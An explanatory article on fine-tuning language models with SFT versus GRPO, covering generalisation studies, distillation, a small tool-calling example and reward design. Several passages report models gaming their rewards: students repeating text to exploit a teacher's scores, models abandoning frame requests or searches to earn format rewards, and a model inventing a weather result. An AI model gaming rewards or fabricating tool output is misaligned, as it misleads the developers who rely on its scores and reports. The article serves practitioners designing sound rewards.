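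In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO raised the model's score when it always chose the most likely token by up to 11.5 points, even though the model did far worse when it sampled randomly (42.5% against 67.3%). This is also evidence against a rule proposed in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), that reinforcement learning helps only when sampling already does better than choosing the most likely token. The paper found that GRPO could not improve a small web agent, a model that operates websites, because the agent did worse when sampling. GRPO trains the model as it samples, so it was training toward a score the agent had already exceeded by choosing the most likely token.

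Learning from failures helps only if the reward identifies them correctly. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend a user's next purchase or film. The data record one next item per user, so the reward counts every other suggestion as wrong, including good ones that similar users chose. Reinforcement learning after SFT improved the top of the list on all five datasets but made the right item less likely to appear among the first few hundred. Chen and colleagues traced this decline to the negative advantages and fixed it by adding a term that preserves the SFT model's ranking of items not sampled in training.

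### When the rules change

The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) is the best-known claim about the two methods. In one of the paper's tasks, a card game, the model has to make 24 from four cards. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10, so a hand of 3, 5, 6 and king has the solution 3 + 5 + 6 + 10. In the test, the king counts as 13, so the same hand needs a different solution, such as (13 − 5) × (6 − 3). Reinforcement learning also improved results under the new rule, while SFT did not. The same happened in a navigation task, including when the visual surroundings changed.

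In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the SFT models trained on the commands up, down, left and right. When the prompt instead said that 1 means up, 2 means down and so on, success rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero.

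The models could still solve the puzzles. Lin and colleagues built a version of the test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words, "up" and "down". The models did about as well as on the original task because they kept writing those words regardless of the instructions. Every training prompt had contained the same instructions, so the models could learn the task during SFT without using them.

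To fix this, the team varied the prompts by picking four random words for each training example to stand for the four directions and explaining them in the prompt. Models trained this way did well with commands they had never seen. Their success in the fake test fell sharply, as expected if they were now following the instructions.

On harder puzzles, with larger grids, more boxes or a fifth card, models trained on written-out reasoning did far better than models trained on bare answers, whose performance dropped sharply. With both varied prompts and reasoning, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement-learning baselines. But the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on a general skill, but it is weaker evidence that a developer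 could skip reinforcement learning altogether.

Leung (2026), in *Why SFT learned the words but GRPO learned the rules*, describes the same failure in a practical project to teach the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 a company's names for building equipment. After SFT, the model gave the right tag when asked "what is the tag for the supply air static pressure setpoint?", but when the request left out the word "tag", it invented SupplyAirStaticPressureSetpoint. Leung reports that more SFT did not fix this, but GRPO did, with about 250 lines of reward code and a quarter of a pass through the data. If Lin and colleagues are right, more varied questions might have worked as well.

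A model trained with GRPO can also learn something too narrow. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50,000 puzzles with GRPO and DAPO's filtering. Each puzzle gives a function on strings of digits and one of its outputs, and asks for two inputs that produce that output. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output 42 could come from 42, 47, 92 or 97. The model can work out the inputs digit by digit, since the first digit must be 4 or 9 and the second 2 or 7, or it can try whole strings one after another.

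On new functions of the familiar kind, the model worked backwards in 85% of its answers and was right about 90% of the time. When the puzzles became harder, it often went back to trying strings until it ran out of tokens, even though the reward was accurate and the model had learned a sound method. The share of answers that worked backwards fell below 50% on the three hardest variants, and accuracy was only 6% when the function changed the length of the string.

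More varied training data helped here too. Pang and Wang gave half the training puzzles a single possible input, which made them no harder and less like the test puzzles. The model then worked backwards nearly twice as often on the harder variants, and its accuracy rose considerably. Together with the Sokoban result, this suggests that the variety of training prompts matters at least as much for generalisation as the choice between SFT and GRPO.

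### A test with three kinds of question

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, varied the size of the model and the kind of question together. Every problem describes ten yes-or-no variables, with the probabilities that connect them, and asks for the probability of one. There are three kinds of question, and a garden sprinkler can illustrate them:

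- **Association:** the sprinkler is on, so how likely is it that the grass is wet?
- **Intervention:** somebody switches the sprinkler on, so how likely is wet grass now?
- **Counterfactual:** the grass was wet, but would it have been wet if the sprinkler had been off?

The team trained Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions of one kind and tested each model on all three kinds. An answer counted as correct if it was within about one percentage point of the correct value. The GRPO models wrote out their reasoning, while the SFT models learned to give the probability straight away. In GRPO, 80% of the reward was for the answer and 20% for its format.

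GRPO did better than SFT on association and intervention questions for the two larger models. SFT did better on every kind of question for the smallest model, and on counterfactual questions for all model sizes. GRPO also did better for both larger models when the test questions were of a different kind from the training questions.

Before GRPO training, the smallest model worked through the probabilities step by step but rarely did so correctly, so there was too little successful reasoning to reinforce. After GRPO, it gave an answer without working through the steps. The larger models kept reasoning and made fewer mistakes in setting up the calculation and carrying it out.

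Part of GRPO's advantage comes from letting the model reason before it answers, since the SFT models had to answer without working through the calculation. The 32-billion-parameter model did better when prompted to reason, without any fine-tuning, than after SFT on bare answers. GRPO also used far more compute. With 8 questions per step and 32 rollouts per question, its 7,500 steps required 1.92 million rollouts, while SFT required none.

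### Forgetting

A model that learns a new task can get worse at old ones. Lin and colleagues cite two studies that compare SFT with reinforcement learning on this point. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, found that SFT causes more forgetting and moves the model further from where it started. Huan and colleagues compared models trained on mathematics and found that reinforcement learning tended to help with other subjects, while SFT often made models worse at non-reasoning tasks.

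The bits from earlier show why the distances can differ so much. Suppose a model solves a problem a quarter of the time. The smallest change that makes it always right is to drop the wrong answers and keep the right ones in their old proportions. Each right answer then becomes four times as likely, so the KL divergence from the original model is

$$\log_2(1/p) = \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

If the model instead learns to reproduce one demonstration with certainty, the divergence is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is that demonstration's original probability. For the 200-token example, that is 64 bits. Both models now solve the problem, but the second model's divergence is 32 times as large.

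The calculation simplifies real training, where thousands of problems share the same parameters and GRPO doesn't necessarily find the smallest change. It also isn't specific to GRPO, since a model trained by SFT on its own correct answers would move toward the same nearby solution. A developer worried about forgetting might therefore get some of the protection by replacing other people's demonstrations with the model's own correct answers.

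### Where demonstrations win

DeepSeek tested both approaches on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on AIME 2024, a result the DAPO team later raised to 50%. According to the report on DeepSeek-R1, the base model scored 72.6% after SFT on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning written by the much larger R1.

This kind of training is called distillation, with R1 as the teacher and the smaller model as the student. It is a strong result for SFT, but it doesn't compare two ways to create a skill, because R1 had learned much of its reasoning through GRPO. The student's training cost also leaves out the cost of that earlier training. This hardly matters to someone who can use a stronger model's solutions, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

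Demonstrations can also supply combinations of skills that the model doesn't find by itself. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) trained models to write programs that combine simpler operations. After SFT with 100 examples at the second level of complexity, a model solved 20.4% of such problems within 64 attempts. GRPO added 2.1 points, but this gain disappeared when the models were allowed 512 attempts. With 250 examples, SFT alone reached 35.2%. GRPO added nothing measurable to that result, or at the third and fourth levels from any starting point.

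An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), seems to conflict with this result. It found that GRPO consistently did better than SFT on new combinations, and that a plain right-or-wrong reward worked about as well as a more elaborate one. It attributes GRPO's advantage to less overfitting to the combinations in the training set. Both results can hold if GRPO makes a model more reliable at using combinations it can already produce, while extra demonstrations add new ones.

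The web-agent study also had a set of tasks on which reinforcement learning did not improve scores from any starting point. Expert demonstrations raised the base model's score on these tasks by 30 points.

### SFT first, then GRPO

Most developers therefore train a model on demonstrations before using GRPO. If a little SFT raises the success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten, the share of groups of eight that contain at least one success rises from under 1% to 57%. SFT raises the success rate across a whole task at once, rather than on single problems as hints do.

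Even *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* began with SFT. Without it, the models' output was too irregular for reinforcement learning to help. The amount of SFT also matters. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, GRPO helped less when the starting model was better, so a developer with plenty of good demonstrations should evaluate the SFT model before paying for rollouts.

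By December 2026, the training stages were no longer clearly separate. Lambert describes a middle stage in which developers train models on high-quality web text and written-out reasoning, and calls it crucial for reinforcement learning at scale. This stage overlaps with SFT so much that Lambert doubts whether any base model trained on hardly any reasoning still exists. Experiments that go "straight from the base model" may therefore include more imitation than the phrase suggests.

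### A teacher that scores the student's own words

On-policy distillation takes its text from the student, as GRPO does, and its guidance from a teacher, as SFT on R1's solutions does. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and gives a probability for every token. As Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, define it, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

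where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. The rest of the update can be the same as in GRPO.

Suppose the student writes "17 × 4 = 58", having given 58 a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives 58 a probability of 0.001, the advantage is $\log(0.001/0.5) \approx -6.2$. If the student instead writes 68, to which it gave a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives 0.99, the advantage is about +0.9. GRPO would apply the same advantage to every token in the answer, but this method penalizes the mistake itself. It also needs no answer key, and the student still learns something from a question it always gets wrong.

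The student needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which a published solution doesn't include. The teacher's agreement is also only a stand-in for correctness. Luo and colleagues trained three student-teacher pairs on 13,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all the students' answers grew to the length limit, many of them repeating the same text, and accuracy fell sharply.

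The formula causes this because once a passage has repeated several times, its next repetition is easy to predict, and the teacher gives it a high probability even though it is useless. This is a form of reward hacking in which the model exploits a teacher instead of a verifier. Repeated tokens had larger advantages than ordinary ones from the start, but they were too rare to matter. After the collapse they made up roughly 30% of the text, with average advantages four to nine times as large.

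Luo and colleagues prevented it by going back to two older tools. They added a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and they put complete, correct solutions into each batch with the ordinary SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}$ is the loss for on-policy distillation and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the solutions. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was 7.2% higher on average than with standard on-policy distillation.

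Several of the large models of 2026 combine all of these methods. In the recipe Lambert describes, developers first use SFT to give one model a foundation in reasoning. They then make several copies and train each to specialize in one domain, with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Finally, a single student model writes its own answers in every domain, and the specialists score each token. Xiaomi introduced this multi-teacher version with MiMo-V2-Flash, and Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that have adopted it. The slow search by reinforcement learning, with one reward per answer, then has to happen only once in each domain, and the final model learns the result from scores on every token.

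## Fine-tuning a small model to call tools

A GRPO project can be much smaller than large developers' training runs. In August 2026, the software company Red Hat published a worked example by Fiona Waters that trains the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to call tools, using 200 examples and one GPU. Accuracy rose from 33% to 67%, but the test had only three prompts, so the model succeeded on two prompts instead of one.

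A tool is a function that other software runs for the model, such as a weather lookup or a calculator. The model writes a call in a fixed notation, for example `get_weather(location="Dublin", unit="celsius")`. A program finds the call in the model's text, runs the function and passes back the result, but it can't run a call if the notation is wrong.

### From a data row to a result

The training examples come from Toucan-1.5M, a collection of tool-calling conversations. GRPO needs only part of each conversation. For a request like the one in Red Hat's weather test, a row could look like this:

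| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | What is the weather in Dublin, in Celsius? |
| Available tools | `get_weather(location, unit)`, `calculate(expression)`, `search_files(query)` |
| Correct call | `get_weather(location="Dublin", unit="celsius")` |

The model receives the first two fields, and the reward function uses the third. A program can check whether the model chose the right tool only if someone has recorded which tool is right, although Red Hat lists "no human labelling required" among GRPO's advantages. Here the dataset already includes the right tool.

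Training runs in five rounds. In each round, the software samples 50 of the 200 examples, the model writes four answers to each, and the reward function scores them. GRPO then updates a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the original weights alone. The whole run uses

$$5 \times 50 \times 4 = 1{,}000 \text{ rollouts}$$

compared with about 1.4 million in the experiment on the sail problem. Red Hat recommends a GPU with at least 40 gigabytes of memory, because the program that generates rollouts and the program that trains the adapter share it.

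Before and after training, the model answered three test prompts. An answer passed if it contained a syntactically correct call to the right function.

| Test prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Fail: wrote prose | Pass |
| Calculator | Fail: did the sum itself | Fail: did the sum itself |
| File search | Pass | Pass |

On the weather prompt, the untrained model wrote that it was "calling get_weather" and then made up a result, 15°C and partly cloudy. The trained model reasoned the same way but wrote an actual call. Red Hat concludes that GRPO taught the model the habit of producing a call that software can read, without adding new knowledge. That seems right, and it fits the evidence that much of GRPO's effect on small models is on the form of their answers.

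### What the example does not test

Three prompts are far too few to measure accuracy. With two successes out of three, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 9% to 99%. If training had changed nothing and the model passed the weather test half the time, it would fail before training and pass afterwards in a quarter of experiments.

The test also doesn't check the arguments, so a call for the weather in Dubai would have passed. It doesn't run the call, and none of the prompts checks whether the model avoids calling tools when it doesn't need them. The calculator result is therefore ambiguous. If the model got the sum right without calling the calculator, the user lost nothing, and whether that counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants.

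Red Hat's curves show the average reward rising during training, which is better evidence that the model learned something, but those scores come from the same 200 examples the model trained on. Red Hat's demo shows that the software runs. A developer who copies it needs a stricter reward and a much larger test.

### Building a reward from parts

A stricter reward can give separate credit for valid syntax ($S$), the right tool ($T$) and the right arguments ($A$), each 1 or 0:

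$$r = 0.2\,S + 0.3\,T + 0.5\,A$$

The tool counts only if the syntax is valid, and the arguments count only if the tool is right. The weights are for illustration. The table compares this reward with one that gives a point only for a completely correct call:

| Rollout | Reward from parts | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up forecast in prose | 0 | −1.13 | 0 | −0.58 |
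| `get_time(location="Dublin")` | 0.2 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.58 |
| `get_weather(location="Dubai", unit="celsius")` | 0.5 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.58 |
| `get_weather(location="Dublin", unit="celsius")` | 1.0 | +1.53 | 1 | +1.73 |

Partial credit helps most at the start. If the group contained only the first three rollouts, the all-or-nothing reward would be zero for each of them and the model would learn nothing, while the reward from parts would still make calls to the right tool more likely. But partial credit can also reinforce mistakes. In the third row, a call for the wrong city has a positive advantage, so it becomes more likely. This matters less as correct calls become common, because they raise the group's average reward and make the advantage of a half-right call negative.

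Some requests need no tool. If the user says "thanks", the formula would give a polite reply a reward of 0 and a pointless weather call a reward of 0.2. Such prompts therefore need a separate rule, for example a reward of 1 for making no call.

### When one part outweighs the rest

Part of the reward misdirects training if the model can earn it more easily than by doing the task. This happened in *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames. It can then request frames from a particular stretch of the video, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. When the researchers added a reward for correct format about as large as the reward for a correct answer, the model quickly stopped requesting frames and looking up frame numbers.

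Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time if it answers at once, always in valid format. If it requests frames first, it makes a format error 30% of the time and earns nothing, but otherwise it is right half the time. With 1 point for a correct answer and $w$ points for valid format, the average rewards are

$$\text{answer at once: } 0.30 + w \qquad\qquad \text{request frames first: } 0.7 \times (0.5 + w) = 0.35 + 0.7w$$

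Requesting frames gets a higher reward than answering immediately only if $w$ is below about 0.17. At $w = 1$, answering immediately gets 1.30 and requesting frames gets 1.05, so training favours guessing. This is also hard to undo, because once no rollout in a group requests frames, GRPO has no successful request to reinforce.

He and colleagues dropped the format reward. The model still had a reason to write valid requests, because an invalid one ended the attempt and lost the chance of a correct answer. They also tried rewarding the actions themselves:

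- A bonus for every action, whether or not the answer was right, often made the model repeat one simple action in a loop.
- A bonus that grew with the number of turns made training collapse, even when only correct answers could earn it.
- A bonus for particular actions, paid only with a correct answer, was stable. But the model sometimes took actions that contradicted its own reasoning and was right by luck, so the team added a rule-based check that gave those attempts zero.

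In the final version, looking up a frame number earned a bonus of 0.5, while requesting frames earned only 0.02. A program can check whether a frame number is right but not whether the requested frames helped.

Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, found a different drawback. They used PPO, not GRPO, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer two questions at once by searching Wikipedia, while keeping only a short running summary of what it had found. In one version, a turn with incorrect tags ended immediately and lost the model a point. The model learned faster with this penalty, but it wrote less and finished with a score of 0.466 out of 2, compared with 0.709 when it was rewarded only for correct answers. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it settled on short, valid outputs before it had learned to keep useful notes.

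Even without the penalty, the model began to search less from about step 150 while its reward kept rising, perhaps because fewer searches meant fewer format errors. It began to search more again only after step 200. A developer who had stopped training at step 200 because the reward looked good would have had a model that answered without looking things up.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward gave format and accuracy equal weight without this problem, probably because the model could wrap any line of reasoning in the required tags. In FrameThinker, valid format competed with the behaviour the team wanted. For tool calls, it is probably safer to make valid syntax a condition for earning the other parts of the reward than to give it a large reward of its own. If the model almost never writes a valid call, a little SFT can teach the notation first. FrameThinker used 2,392 examples for this.

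### What hosted services ask for

A developer who doesn't want to run GPUs can pay a cloud company to do the training. The developer uploads prompts and a reward function, which these services call a grader, and then uses the trained model through the same company. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft have sold this as reinforcement fine-tuning, but OpenAI's version is no longer open to new customers.

| | OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock |
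|---|---|---|
| New customers | Not accepted since May 2026 | Accepted |
| Models | o4-mini | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B |
| Data | Prompts, plus any fields the grader needs | Prompts, plus a reference answer or scoring criteria |
| Suggested start | Several dozen to a few hundred examples | 100 to 200 examples |
| Size limits | At most 50,000 | At least 100 (for Nova) |
| Graders | Exact match, text similarity, a model judge, Python code, or a mix | The customer's own code or a model judge |
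| Price per training hour | $100, plus the model judge's tokens | $80 for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B |

Both services take JSONL, a text file with one record per line. The sample record in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* contains a question about whether a company has a dedicated security team, with separate fields for the correct verdict, "yes", and a one-sentence explanation. Half the reward is for matching the verdict exactly, and the other half is a model judge's score for the explanation. OpenAI advises customers to make tasks hard to guess, but its own example has only three possible verdicts, so a blind guess earns the verdict half of the reward a third of the time.

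OpenAI is ending its service, and existing customers can start new jobs only before January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The company also scheduled o4-mini, the only model the service trains, to shut down on October 23, 2026, along with its fine-tuned versions. Developers can lose a hosted model they trained when the provider retires its base model, but they can keep using a downloaded copy of Qwen3-4B.

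Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, states in *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* that Bedrock uses GRPO. Customers can also train on logs of their past requests to a model, according to AWS's *Prepare data for Amazon Nova models*, although these logs record the model's answers without showing whether they were right. Since March 2026, Amazon SageMaker has also offered reinforcement fine-tuning for Qwen3 4B, the size Red Hat used, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

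In May 2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine tuning* listed two models, o4-mini (generally available) and GPT-5 (private preview). The data format is similar to OpenAI's, but the last message in each record must come from the user, and customers must supply both a training set and a validation set. OpenAI scheduled both models for retirement from its own service in late 2026, so before preparing any data, a developer should ask Microsoft how long it will keep them.

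OpenAI's guide describes one step of a real 20-step job, in which the service scored about 500 rollouts and took 731 seconds. If every step took that long, the job would last about four hours and cost about $400 at OpenAI's hourly price, or roughly 4 cents per rollout. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* also uses a four-hour job as its example. The company does not charge for time spent waiting in a queue or screening the data. The Amazon prices come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list. AWS also charges $1.95 a month to store each trained model.

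AWS claims an average accuracy gain of 66% over base models in *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025). In its guide, AWS weakens this to "up to 66% on average", which is hard to make sense of. If the figure is relative, it could describe a rise from 30% to 50% or from 3% to 5%. A comparison with the base model also doesn't show how much a better prompt or SFT would have improved accuracy.

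### Checks before training

The first thing to measure is how often the base model already succeeds. OpenAI warns that training is useless if every answer gets the lowest score or every answer gets the highest. AWS recommends SFT first if rewards are consistently 0%, and suggests that training may be unnecessary above 95%. An average can hide groups whose answers all get the same score and so provide no training signal. It is therefore better to sample a full group for each prompt and count how many groups contain both good and bad answers. With Red Hat's groups of four and a 10% success rate on every prompt, only 34% of groups would be mixed, or about 17 of the 50 in each round.

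The next check is to run the verifier on answers whose correct verdict is already known. For the Dublin request, a short list might be:

| Answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The correct call | Accept |
| The same call with its arguments in the other order | Accept |
| The same call with "Dublin, Ireland" as the location | Accept, if the weather service does |
| Prose that names the tool and its arguments, then makes up a forecast | Reject |
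| A call for the weather in Dubai | Reject |
| The correct call, followed by calls to every other tool | Reject |

The fourth answer came from Red Hat's untrained model. It contains the words "get_weather", "Dublin" and "celsius", so a verifier that only searched for those words would accept it, and GRPO would then reinforce the behaviour it was supposed to remove. A verifier that looks for the right call anywhere in the text would wrongly accept the last answer. In addition to writing test cases by hand, a developer should label a sample of the model's own answers. Even if the verifier rejects all of 100 bad answers, its true false-positive rate could be about 3%. Someone should also keep reading the highest-scoring answers during the run.

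The test set has to stay out of training and be large enough to show a difference in accuracy. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 29 points with three prompts, 3.5 points with 200 and 1.6 points with 1,000. The set should include some requests that need no tool. It should also include tools that never appear in training, to show whether the model has learned to read a tool's description or has only memorised names. Choosing the best checkpoint requires a separate validation set. OpenAI's service uses one to keep the three checkpoints with the highest rewards.

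Finally, GRPO is worth using only if it beats simpler methods on the same test. The Toucan conversations already contain tool calls, so a developer can run SFT on the same 200 examples without generating rollouts. SFT is often enough when good demonstrations are available, but not always. Zhou and colleagues also trained their search model on demonstrations from GPT-4o, and it scored 0.433 on the two-question task, compared with 0.709 after reinforcement learning. With six questions at once, it scored 0.088 out of 6 after SFT and 1.630 after reinforcement learning. An even simpler method, which needs no training, is to put one correct call in the prompt as an example. Red Hat's model already chose the right tool for the weather and only failed to write the call properly, so an example might have fixed that.
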